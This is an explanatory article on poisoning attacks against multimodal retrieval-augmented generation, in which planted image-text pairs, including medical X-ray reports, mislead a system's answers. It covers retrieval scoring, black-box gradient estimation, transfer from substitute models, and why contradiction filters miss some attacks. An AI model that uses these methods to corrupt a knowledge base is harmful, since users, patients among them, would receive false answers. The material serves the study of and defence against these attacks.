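# Contradictory image-text pairs as attacks on vision-language retrieval and answer generation

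## How systems retrieve image-text pairs and answer from them

Many AI systems answer a question by searching a store of captioned images and then writing an answer from the results. This is called multimodal retrieval-augmented generation (multimodal RAG). The search uses a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers and treats a small angle between two lists as a sign that the items belong together. An attacker who can add to the store can submit a contradictory pair, meaning an image and a text that cannot both be true of the same scene, patient or object, and can make the search rank it as a close match. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) presents the first attack that plants image-text pairs to corrupt a multimodal RAG system's answers. Several later attacks target medical systems, whose stores hold X-rays and radiologists' reports.

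Operators accept the risk because retrieval makes answers more accurate. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o true-or-false questions about chest X-rays. The model answered 67.4% correctly on its own and averaged 89.6% when it could search an untampered store.

### One space for images and texts

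An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two encoders side by side, one for images and one for text, on 400 million image-caption pairs. Their model, CLIP, gives both kinds of vector the same length, so a photograph and a sentence become points in one joint embedding space. The usual measure of closeness there is cosine similarity:

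$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. Dividing by both vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

CLIP's encoders learn where to put things by contrast. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which gives an $N \times N$ grid with the true pairs on its diagonal. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

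$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction compares image $i$'s score for its own caption with its scores for all $N$ captions. The second does the same for caption $i$ across all $N$ images. Both approach 1, and the loss approaches zero, when each matching pair scores far higher than the mismatched ones. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, sets how much a small lead counts. At $\tau = 0.05$, a lead of 0.1 in cosine multiplies a caption's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image's own caption was compared with 32,767 wrong ones. The loss does not measure whether a caption is true. It falls as an image's score for its own caption rises relative to its scores for the other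 captions in the batch.

Newer embedding models have largely kept this loss but changed the network. Google trained Gemini Embedding 2 with a contrastive loss over cosine similarities, adding for many examples a "hard negative", a wrong match that resembles the right one (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*). Unlike CLIP, which needs a separate encoder for each kind of input, Gemini Embedding 2 can process an image and its text together in one network and return a single vector of 3,072 numbers for the combination. The model became generally available on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's product page, *Gemini Embedding 2*. *Building with Gemini Embedding 2* (Löber, Loher and colleagues, 2026) presents it to developers for use in multimodal RAG.

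Several other multimodal embedding models exist. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL-Embedding in January 2026. *WeMM-Embedding* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent model that brought improvements in 14 online A/B tests inside WeChat applications. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open Google model that covers text, images, audio and video. Amazon Nova MME and Voyage-3.5-multimodal are commercial alternatives. Retrieval errors are still common. On MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the right image first for 62.9% of captions, compared with 57.2% for the Amazon model and 58.1% for the Voyage model.

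### From a question to an answer

Suppose a shopper asks a furniture shop's assistant what colour the seat of the "Alder" chair is. *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for text-only questions like this. The shop keeps a knowledge base in which each entry is an image-text pair, here a product photograph and its caption. It can compute the vectors for all entries in advance. When the question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector, computes its similarity to every entry, and keeps the few most similar (five, in the runs where Ha and colleagues used a reranker).

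The reranker then reorders those few entries. In this pipeline, it is a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model is asked whether an entry's image and caption are relevant to the question, and the entry's score is the probability it gives to "Yes". The one or two highest-scoring entries go to the generator, a second multimodal language model, which answers the question using those entries and what it learned in training.

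Retrieval uses two passes to balance speed and thoroughness. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for each pass. The embedding model processes the question and the entry separately, and comparing the two resulting vectors is fast enough to do across a whole store. The reranker processes them together, so it can relate each detail of the question to each detail of the entry, but it needs a full run of a large model for every candidate.

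A reranker gives limited protection because it scores relevance, and a false caption about the right object can still be relevant. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) included a reranker in the medical system they attacked, and they warn that it can still give high scores to planted entries that mimic clinical phrasing.

Good retrieval does not guarantee a good answer either. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) found that without any attack, CLIP ranked a correct entry first for 96.5% of 230 questions, but the generator LLaVA, an open vision-language model, matched the reference answer for only 59.6%. Strict exact-match marking may explain some of that gap. Still, an attack can succeed at one stage and fail at the next, so researchers score the stages separately.

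### What the score compares

An attacker has to get an image-text pair retrieved and then have it mislead the generator. Retrieval depends on which half of the pair the retriever scores, and misleading the generator depends on which half it receives, both of which vary between published systems.

In Ha and colleagues' pipeline, the retriever scores each stored image against the text query by cosine similarity, $\cos(f_T(q), f_I(I))$, where $f_T$ and $f_I$ are the text and image encoders. The caption does not affect this first ranking, so an attacker must alter the image to get the entry retrieved. The attacker can then put the false claim in the caption, which the reranker and generator do receive. Ha and colleagues report that poisoning methods from text-only systems, which change only the text, do little against this kind of retrieval.

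A clinician's system may instead use an image as the query. Yang and colleagues study retrieval that compares the query image with the stored images, $\cos(f_I(I_q), f_I(I))$, so the stored image again determines the ranking. They add a bounded perturbation to the planted image, changing its pixels so little that people hardly notice, and write the misleading diagnosis into the accompanying report.

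Zuo and colleagues score the whole query, image and question together, against the whole stored pair, and *Poisoned-MRAG* does likewise. Here both halves count, and a gain in either can make up for a weakness in the other. Edemacu and Shokri use a simpler mixture for text queries:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\cos(q,I)+(1-\alpha)\cos(q,t)$$

In this shorthand, $q$, $I$ and $t$ are the vectors of the question, the stored image and the stored text, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the image. Their attacker can rewrite the text but cannot change the image. The attack works because the text contributes to the score; if $\alpha$ were 1, rewriting the text could not change the ranking.

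The last design ignores any caption the attacker supplies. A model writes a new caption for every stored image, and the retriever compares the text query with that caption. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacks such a system and another that compares text directly with images. The attacker edits a small detail of a genuine photograph, such as the number of toes on a rooster. The generated caption covers the main content and tends to omit the detail, so the image still matches the question. The question later directs the generator to that detail. The falsehood had to be in the picture because the generator in these tests received only images.

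None of these scores measures how similar an entry's image is to its own text. The system uses this within-pair similarity only if the operator adds a check for mismatched entries. Edemacu and Shokri's attacker prepares for such a check by discarding any false text whose similarity to its image falls below a set threshold.

### A worked example

This example returns to the shopper's question, using vectors of two numbers where a real model would have hundreds or thousands. The question's vector is (1, 0), and the retriever compares it with the vectors of stored images. The attacker's entry, C, has a photograph of the Alder chair with a green seat and a caption that describes the seat as white.

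| Entry | Image vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| A: the shop's photograph of the Alder chair | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 |
| B: a different chair | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 |
| C: the attacker's entry as first drafted | (0.72, 0.69) | 0.72 |
| C after a slight change to its image | (0.82, 0.57) | 0.82 |

If the retriever keeps one entry, the first draft of C scores below A and the shopper gets the right colour. Raising C's score by 0.10, which means turning its vector by about nine degrees, ranks C first and removes A from the evidence. If the retriever keeps two entries, C is retrieved without any tampering because it only has to outscore B. In general, when the system keeps $k$ entries, a planted entry must outscore the $k$-th best genuine one.

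Suppose the attacker cannot alter the photograph and the shop uses the mixed score. Let A's caption have a cosine of 0.76 with the question. With equal weights, A scores 0.78, and C's caption must exceed 0.84 to win, which a caption that echoes the question might manage. With $\alpha = 0.8$, A scores 0.792 and C's caption would have to exceed 1.08, which is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The operator may have chosen this weight purely for search quality, but here it prevents an attacker from winning by changing the caption alone. It also makes altering the image more valuable to an attacker.

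The margins depend on the subject. Yang and colleagues point out that chest X-rays look much alike, so their vectors lie close together. A small shift can then move a planted image ahead of many genuine entries, but a great many others lie just as close to any given query, so a few planted images may still miss the top places.

### Who can add entries, and what they know

Some knowledge bases draw on the open web, including pages that anyone can edit or post to. *Poisoned-MRAG* considers Wikipedia and Reddit as sources. Others accept uploads, such as product listings written by sellers on a shopping site. Edemacu and Shokri also mention news archives, where outsiders may supply the captions while staff control the pictures. Zuo and colleagues describe a "semi-open" medical knowledge base, which users cannot edit directly but which is updated periodically from user contributions or automated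 pipelines. In each case, an attacker can add material through ordinary channels without breaking in, although moderation may stop some submissions.

The published attacks assume quite different powers, and their success figures mean little without them.

| Attack | What the attacker may add or change | Knows the questions in advance | Access to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | New pairs: one per question, or one or five for all questions | Yes | None, the retriever only, or all three stages |
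| Yang and colleagues | New pairs, under 1% of the knowledge base | No, but has a sample of similar entries | Image encoder, white-box or black-box |
| Zuo and colleagues | New pairs, through updates | Yes | None for some false captions; gradients for optimised pairs |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Text only, in new or existing entries | Yes | None |
| Liang and colleagues | One new image per question, no text | Yes | None |

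White-box access means that the attacker can see a model's parameters and compute its gradients. A gradient lists how much the score would change for a tiny change in each pixel, so the attacker can use it to decide how to alter the image. An attacker with black-box access can't see the parameters or compute the gradients directly. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the gradient by shifting the image slightly in many random directions and recording how the similarity changes. Their attacker still needs a similarity score, or the vector used to compute it, for every shifted image, and a chatbot that returns only a written answer provides neither. Liang and colleagues assume less access, since their attacker doesn't query the target system while making the image.

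An attacker can also develop an attack on a substitute model. Ha and colleagues optimised planted images against CLIP and found that they also worked on other retrievers, including OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Often no substitute is necessary. Alibaba, Tencent and OpenAI have published the weights of embedding models. If a shop runs one of those unmodified, anyone can download the same model and compute exact gradients without access to the shop's servers.

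## What counts as a contradiction between an image and its text

In the furniture example, the attacker's photograph shows a green seat and the caption describes it as white, so anyone who sees the whole entry can tell that something is wrong. But in several attacks that researchers present as cross-modal, the image and text of the poisoned entry agree, and only someone with outside knowledge could tell that the entry is false.

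### A definition from visual entailment

*Visual Entailment* (2019) introduced a task in which a model classifies how a sentence relates to an image. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) defines the three possible answers. An image entails a sentence if it holds enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is true, and contradicts it if it holds enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is false. Every other pair is neutral.

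Sets make this exact. Let $A$ be the possible situations in which the subject would look as it does in the image, and $B$ the possible situations in which the text is true. Then

$$\text{entailment: } A\subseteq B \qquad\quad \text{contradiction: } A\cap B=\varnothing \qquad\quad \text{neutral: neither of these}$$

For the photograph of the Alder chair, every situation in $A$ has a green seat. A caption that says the seat is white is true in none of them, so the pair is contradictory. A caption that says the chair was made in Portugal is neutral, because the photograph fits a Portuguese chair and a Polish one equally well.

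If $A$ and $B$ do not overlap, the real situation cannot lie in both, so the image, the text or both must be false of the pair's subject. The contradiction does not show which. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025), a benchmark of photographs with contradictory captions, mentions a radiology report that refers to the wrong patient. The scan and the report may each be accurate about a different patient.

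The definition also requires that both halves concern the same thing. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which presents the text-only dataset behind the visual task, gives the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. The format of a knowledge base implies a shared subject, since each entry presents its image and text as evidence about one thing.

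Omissions are harder to judge. *VEglue* (2024) treats a picture of a boy alone as contradicting a sentence about a boy and a girl. That is reasonable if the sentence lists what is in the frame, but newspaper captions and medical reports often mention things the picture does not show.

Even with a definition, people disagree about particular pairs. The first visual entailment dataset was built from pairs of sentences that people had already labelled, by replacing the first sentence with the photograph it described and keeping the label. A photograph contains more than its caption, so many labels no longer fitted. Do and colleagues checked 150 of the pairs labelled neutral and found that 30.6% of the labels were wrong. Crowd workers relabelled the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets and changed 21% of them to contradictions. When three of the researchers independently labelled 100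 random pairs, all three agreed on only 54. They attributed the disagreements to emotions read from faces, matters of taste, and loose terms such as "crowded".

### Pairs that only resemble contradictions

An unrelated image and text do not contradict each other, because both can be true. For example, a photograph of the Alder chair filed with the shop's opening hours is useless as evidence but not contradictory. One of the attacks by Ha and colleagues produces a similar pair, in which the image starts as random noise and the caption contains only the claim that the entry is relevant to every question.

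In another kind of entry, the image and text agree but are both false. If the attacker generates a picture of the Alder with a white seat and captions it "white seat", the image entails the text, so comparing the two cannot expose the falsehood.

An entry can also be internally consistent but conflict with another entry or with what the generator learned in training. Popordanoska and colleagues distinguish these knowledge conflicts from contradictions between an image and its text. The distinction matters to an operator because a new entry that conflicts with older ones may be correct. If the shop starts selling the Alder in blue only, the first accurate entry will conflict with every older one, and a rule that rejected all conflicting entries would keep the data store permanently out of date.

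### Kinds of contradiction

Popordanoska and colleagues built their test pairs by having a language model change exactly one element of each caption in a set of captioned photographs. The human-checked set has 655 pairs with a changed object and 634 with a changed attribute, which can be a count. The table lists counts separately from other attributes and adds kinds of contradiction that matter in medicine and news.

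| Kind | The image shows | The text describes | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A snowboarder | A skier | A look at the picture |
| Attribute | A white cat | A black cat | A look at the picture |
| Count | Three chairs | Four chairs | Counting |
| Relation | A dog in front of a man | A dog behind a man | Finding both and comparing their positions |
| Negation | A fractured bone | No abnormalities | Medical training and a search of the whole image |
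| Severity | A massive build-up of fluid around a lung | A moderate one | Medical training and an agreed scale |
| Identity | One patient's scan | Another patient's findings | Usually the patient records |
| Date | A flood in 2018 | A flood in 2025 | Usually the photograph's source |

Contradictions about relations are harder for models to detect than contradictions about objects and attributes. The supplement to *CLASH* describes 271 extra pairs in which the caption gets a spatial relation wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the answer "conflicting information" for 68.2% of them, compared with 86.8% in the main set.

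People disagree about severity. The rules for building *CLASH* exclude words such as "large" and "moderate" as subjective, which keeps the benchmark's answers clear. Yang and colleagues use similar words to attack medical systems, changing "massive" or "acute" findings to "moderate" or "chronic" ones. A detector's score on *CLASH* is therefore a poor guide to how well it would handle their altered reports.

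### Wrong captions found by search

An attacker can create a contradiction of identity or date without editing the image or the text, by pairing a genuine photograph with the genuine caption of another photograph. *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) showed that a computer can find convincing pairs by search alone, using pictures and captions from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post.

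Random combinations would have been too easy to spot. Given a news caption, its own photograph and four random ones, CLIP chose the right photograph 97.4% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore searched for plausible substitutes in four ways:

- the photograph with the highest CLIP similarity to the caption;
- the photograph whose own caption was most similar to the target caption;
- a photograph of the same person in a different context;
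- a photograph of the same type of scene from a different event.

The two items had to be at least 30 days apart to avoid accidental true matches. Except in the search for the same person, the two captions could not share any named person, place or organisation. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the earthquake and tsunami, the first method returned an image of a flood in New York. The last method returned an image of a highway in Chile that an earthquake had destroyed.

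They then discarded the substitutes that CLIP scored furthest below the true photograph, until the substitute scored at least as high as the true photograph in half of the remaining cases. Given a caption and both photographs, CLIP could then do no better than chance at picking the true one. The finished dataset has about 988,000 pairs, half of them genuine. Once the vectors had been computed, matching 400,000 captions took one to two hours on eight GPUs. The method does not alter any images, so anyone with a large photo archive could use it to produce entries for a knowledge base.

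Luo and colleagues showed each of 200 pairs to five crowd workers and told the workers not to use a search engine. The workers accepted 96.2% of the genuine pairs but recognised only 35.0% of the false ones on average. All five workers missed the mismatch in 31 of the 100 false pairs. The researchers estimated that 67% of those 31 could be solved by someone who knew more about who was in the picture and other context.

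Some of the rest may not be visual contradictions. Luo and colleagues found captions so generic that they would suit any photograph of the person named, and trained a filter to remove most of them. Other captions name people who are absent from the picture, as genuine news captions sometimes do. In one false pair in the dataset, the caption mentions Mitt Romney and Rand Paul at a rally, but the photograph shows only Romney. The label "falsified" means that a program swapped the photograph, so the image may hold no evidence against the caption.

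Researchers now call such pairs out of context. *NepOOC-M* (2026) explains that the image is authentic but the caption takes it out of its original setting. *MultiCaption* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the detection problem. In the first, the checker has the photograph's original caption and can look for a contradiction between the two texts. In the second, it has only the image and the suspect caption. The first is easier, but it applies to a knowledge base only if the genuine entry for the same photograph is already there.

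A model can score well on *NewsCLIPpings* by measuring similarity instead of checking facts. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on only the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and it labelled 80.7% of the pairs correctly. Their CLIP model was larger than the one Luo and colleagues had filtered against, which may explain why similarity was still informative. Adding similarities to images and texts from a web search raised accuracy to 90.0%, level with far more complex systems. The search tends to return the original news article for a genuine pair and unrelated material for a false one.

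That shortcut works less well when someone changes a name, date or place in the right caption. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that performance fell on these miscaptioned images, which make up 338 of the 1,000 examples in VERITE, a human-annotated benchmark. This is the more worrying result for knowledge bases, because an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer would naturally change only the relevant fact.

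*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) describes a detector that breaks a post into separate claims and can decline to decide when it has too little evidence. Its macro-F1, the average over the two classes of a score combining precision and recall, is 91.2% on *NewsCLIPpings* and 75.8% on VERITE. Ni illustrates the remaining difficulty with an aerial photograph of a flood and a caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. The photograph shows the flooding but not the place or date. A news report of a flood in City A would not settle whether the caption is correct, since it does not mention this photograph. The source record settles it by showing that a Japanese government agency took the photograph over Mabi in July 2018.

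*RCMN* (2026) describes two other recent attempts to trace the photograph. COVE reconstructs parts of an image's original context before judging the caption, and M4FC includes verifying the location.

### Attacks whose image and text agree

An X-ray showing consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, directly contradicts a report of clear lungs. A radiologist could see the contradiction from the entry alone, but a software engineer maintaining the knowledge base probably could not. If the report is accurate and someone attached the wrong patient's X-ray, the image is the part to remove.

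Zuo and colleagues describe their Cross-Modal Conflict Injection (CMCI) attack as planting contradictions between images and reports. However, their published objective rewards only high similarity between the image and text in a pair and a high probability of a chosen wrong answer, such as "Normal Bone". An image and a report that both show a healthy bone could satisfy both criteria without contradicting each other. Their case study contrasts consolidation with clear lungs, but those are the model's answers before and after the attack, not the image and text of a planted entry.

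In the basic attack by Ha and colleagues, the image and caption agree by design. In one example, a singer wore a black dress to a gala. The attacker writes a caption about a white dress and has an image generator draw a matching picture. Ha and colleagues also tried false captions with the original, true photographs, which creates contradictory pairs. With one retrieved entry and no reranker, the contradictory pairs produced the attacker's answer for 4.8% of questions, compared with 22.4% for the matching fakes.

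The medical reports of Yang and colleagues are harder to classify. A radiologist might call "moderate" wrong for a given X-ray or accept it as a cautious reading. When the attackers change the diagnosis, they choose a disease that looks similar on the image, so that the generator will treat the report as another possible interpretation. Under the definition, they try to keep $A$ and $B$ overlapping while moving the real situation outside $B$.

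The rooster photograph that Liang and colleagues edited to show the wrong number of toes also agrees with its text. A caption such as "a rooster standing on grass" correctly describes both the real bird and the edited image. The text is true and the image is false, but the image still entails the text. When the system writes its own captions, they almost automatically agree with the image because they describe whatever it shows.

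A check that compares an entry's image with its text can find only disagreement between the two. Zuo and colleagues recommend scoring each pair for entailment and dropping those with a strong contradiction. A perfect check of this kind would catch the X-ray paired with a report of clear lungs, but it would miss the white dress and the rooster.

Ha and colleagues tested a cruder consistency filter, which rejects entries whose image and text have low similarity. When set to reject 5% of genuine entries, it caught none of the poisoned ones. A better contradiction detector would not have helped with the white dress, because the image and text in that pair do not contradict each other. To catch it, an operator would need a genuine photograph of the event, a record of where the picture came from, or some other source for the fact.

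| Case | Do image and text disagree? | Is either false? | Who could notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray showing consolidation, report of clear lungs | Yes, visibly | At least one, usually the report | A radiologist who sees the entry |
| Generated picture of a white dress, caption "white", real dress black | No | Both | Someone who knows the event or finds a genuine photograph |
| True photograph, caption from another event | Yes, but often only about who, where or when | The caption, as a description of this photograph | Someone who recognises the subject or traces the photograph |
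| Report that changes only the severity | Slightly, and experts may differ | The report | A radiologist, most easily with the original report |
| Edited image, correct caption that omits the edited detail | No | The image | Someone who knows the detail or has the original image |
| Chair photograph filed with opening hours | No, they are unrelated | Neither | Anyone who sees the entry |
| Accurate new entry that conflicts with older ones | No | Neither | Someone who compares entries and knows which is current |

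## Why contradictory images and texts can be close without any tampering

A false caption can have high similarity to a photograph because it names most of what the photograph shows. For a photograph of the Alder chair with a green seat, the caption "The Alder chair with a white seat" has only one wrong word. Encoders such as CLIP respond strongly to the things a caption mentions, but only weakly to negation and to how those things are related. An attacker can therefore create many contradictory pairs that already have high within-pair similarity, without altering the images.

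### What the training loss leaves out

CLIP's loss compares each image's own caption with the others in its batch, most of which describe unrelated scenes. An encoder can pick "a dog behind a fence" out of thousands of captions about kitchens and beaches using little more than "dog" and "fence". It needs "behind" only if the batch also has a caption about a dog in front of a fence.

The training loss also gives an encoder little reason to learn negation. Suppose an encoder gives a caption and its negation the same score. If both are in the batch, the true caption can get at most half the weight, so the image's term in the loss is at least $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the negation is absent, the term can fall almost to zero. If one image in a thousand had its negated caption in the batch, ignoring the word "no" would add only about 0.0007 to the average loss. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports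 negation in at most 0.7% of pretraining captions, and few of those would be the exact opposite of another caption in the same batch.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how much retrieval depends on word order by shuffling every word in the captions. On MSCOCO, CLIP put the right photograph in its top five for 55.7% of the original captions and 42.2% of the shuffled ones. They describe such losses as marginal, which understates the loss of about a quarter of CLIP's successes. Still, CLIP could match the rest without the original word order. They infer that contrastive training gives a model little incentive to learn word order.

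### Same words, different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 examples written by experts. Each has two photographs and two captions made of the same words, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model earns the text score if it rates each photograph higher with its own caption than with the other caption. It earns the image score if it rates each caption higher with its own photograph than with the other photograph, and the group score if it does both.

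| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

CLIP can score below chance because its errors are systematic. If one photograph scores higher than the other with both captions, CLIP fails the example. Thrush and colleagues suspect this happens often, because most models had a group score of zero on photographs from the same series.

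Some of Winoground's difficulty is unrelated to word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text. The ARO benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues is simpler and much larger. In 23,937 cases, the model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and in another 28,748, between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing would get half right, while CLIP got 59% of the first kind and 62% of the second.

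Other models of the time did better on some of this. BLIP, another vision-language model, matched attributes to objects correctly in 88% of cases. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes CLIP's problem to the comparison between image and text, not to either encoder. But if a shop runs plain CLIP, an attacker can often swap the colours of two objects in a caption with almost no loss of similarity to the image.

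### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, which has about 79,000 examples. In one task, the model picks the correct description of a picture from four. On photographs from VOC2007, a standard object-recognition dataset, CLIP got 82% of the questions right when the correct answer was that something was present, but 3% when it was that something was absent, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

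The 3% is due to the wording of the wrong options. For a picture of a dog, "this image does not include a cat" is true and "this image does not include a dog" is false, but only the false one names something in the picture, so a model that ignores "not" will choose it. Larger versions of CLIP, with up to 632 million parameters, had the same problem.

In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer (2024) located parts of CLIP's text encoder that process negation, but negation has too little effect on the final vector. Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 positive and 24 negative sentences about each of several objects, and CLIP's vectors for the two groups overlapped.

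Negation harms ordinary search less than the multiple-choice results suggest. Adding a negated object to MSCOCO captions lowered the share of searches with the right photograph in the top five from 54.8% to 48.0%. The rest of the caption was usually enough to identify the photograph. That helps honest users, but it also helps attackers, because a false "no" in an entry's text does little to lower the entry's score.

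### "Effusion" and "no effusion"

Radiologists constantly write down what they did not find, so an encoder trained on their reports sees far more negation than CLIP did, but it still has difficulty with it. Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, tested Stanford's CheXagent encoder with 99 prompts about pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. In a two-dimensional plot of the text vectors, naturally worded statements that there was no effusion often lay near statements that there was. Searches for X-rays without effusion frequently returned X-rays with it. The test set had only 70 images and covered one finding, so the results illustrate the failure but are weak evidence of how common it is.

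NegBench includes a similar test for lung opacity, a hazy area on an X-ray. Models first chose between "shows Lung Opacity" and "shows Atelectasis" (a collapsed part of the lung), then between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy was lower on the second choice, by 15.8 points for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points for CONCH. The BioMedCLIP figure is more relevant to X-rays because CONCH is a pathology model.

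Erez, Kimhi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these retrieval tests in *CXR-Retrieve*, using 5,159 chest X-rays and 145 short queries. They tested CXR-CLIP, an encoder trained to match X-rays with reports. For queries that named one finding, 50.0% of the top five images had it. For queries of the form "A and no B", only 20.0% met both conditions.

Only 2.7% of the results had both A and B, so the usual explanation, that the system returns what the user excluded, accounts for few of the failures. By subtraction, the labels did not confirm even A in 77.3% of the results. The main effect of mentioning B, even to exclude it, was to make the system worse at finding A. Software extracted the labels from reports and left 81% of them blank. The main test counts a blank for B as an absence, so it may overstate how well the models handle "no B".

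*NAST* (2026) separates the effect of negated wording from that of clinical meaning by replacing "No pneumonia is seen" with "Aerated alveoli are seen", which it treats as equivalent for the same X-ray. It reports that well-known medical vision-language models fail systematically on the negated form.

### Newer embedding models

Embedding models built on multimodal language models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *CORE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding, along with several rerankers. It did not test the commercial models from Google, Amazon or Voyage. The table gives accuracy on captions with swapped objects or attributes from the SugarCrepe++ benchmark, and on NegBench's four-way questions, where guessing gets 25%.

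| Model | Swapped words | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet-CLIP, a CLIP trained on altered captions and images | 40.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8B | 55.7% | 38.9% |
| The same after CORE's training | 63.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a multimodal language model | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Reranker, 8B | 81.6% | 26.1% |
| The same after CORE's training | 83.2% | 69.8% |

The standard reranker handled swapped words well but, surprisingly, did no better than guessing on negation, where the general-purpose model of the same size and family got 73.9%. Song and colleagues attribute this to standard reranker training. A plausible reason is that this training teaches the model to judge relevance, and a caption saying there is no dog is still about dogs.

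Model size did not guarantee accuracy either, since the smaller 2B version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding scored 53.2% on negation. Cutting vectors from 1,536 numbers to 512, which saves storage, lowered accuracy on swapped attributes from 62.3% to 58.9% but barely changed accuracy on replaced attributes.

### The modality gap

The score's absolute value is even less informative than a comparison between captions for one image, because images and texts occupy separate regions of the joint embedding space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They scaled CLIP's vectors for 5,000 MSCOCO pairs to length 1, then averaged the image vectors and the text vectors separately. The two averages were 0.82 apart.

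That distance limits how high even correct captions can score. For two vectors of length 1, $\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(x,y)$. The average squared distance within matching pairs can't be smaller than the squared distance between the two averages, so

$$\text{average cosine of matching pairs}\;\le\;1-\frac{0.82^2}{2}\approx 0.66$$

In practice, CLIP's scores are even lower. *CLIPScore* (2021), a method for grading captions, multiplies the cosine by 2.5, so a raw cosine of 0.4 becomes 1.

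The loss does not correct this because it depends only on differences between similarities. Adding a constant $c$ to every similarity in a batch multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by $e^{c/\tau}$, which cancels. The loss is the same whether correct captions score 0.3 or 0.6, as long as the wrong ones are lower by the same amount.

Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* argues that it exists before training because each untrained encoder maps its inputs to a narrow cone, and the two encoders' cones differ. The contrastive loss then keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap still appeared in a simulation that removed those starting conditions, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other suggested causes, including too little training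 and captions that leave out much of the image. It also notes that closing the gap after training can make a model worse at its tasks.

The gap affects operators either way. A cut-off chosen for comparing texts with texts will be wrong for comparing texts with images, and one chosen for CLIP may be wrong for another encoder. If a store mixes text-only and image-only entries, the texts will tend to rank higher for a text query.

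### One photograph and four captions

The next table shows how four captions score against the photograph of the Alder chair. The cosines, $s$, are invented to follow the NegBench pattern, but the temperature, $\tau = 0.01$, is the one CLIP learned. The weight is $e^{s/\tau}$ divided by its value for the first caption.

| Caption | True? | Cosine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a chair | Yes | 0.29 | 1 |
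| A photo with no chair | No | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| A photo with no teapot | Yes | 0.19 | 0.00005 |
| A photo of a teapot | No | 0.18 | 0.00002 |

The order of the captions depends on whether they mention a chair, not on whether they are true. A cut-off at 0.25 would accept the false caption "no chair" and reject the true caption "no teapot".

If a training batch contains only the first and last captions, the first gets nearly all the weight and the loss for this image is close to zero, so training changes very little. If the batch also contains "no chair", the first caption's weight falls to 73% and the loss rises to 0.31. Training therefore pushes the first caption and "no chair" apart only when both are in the batch.

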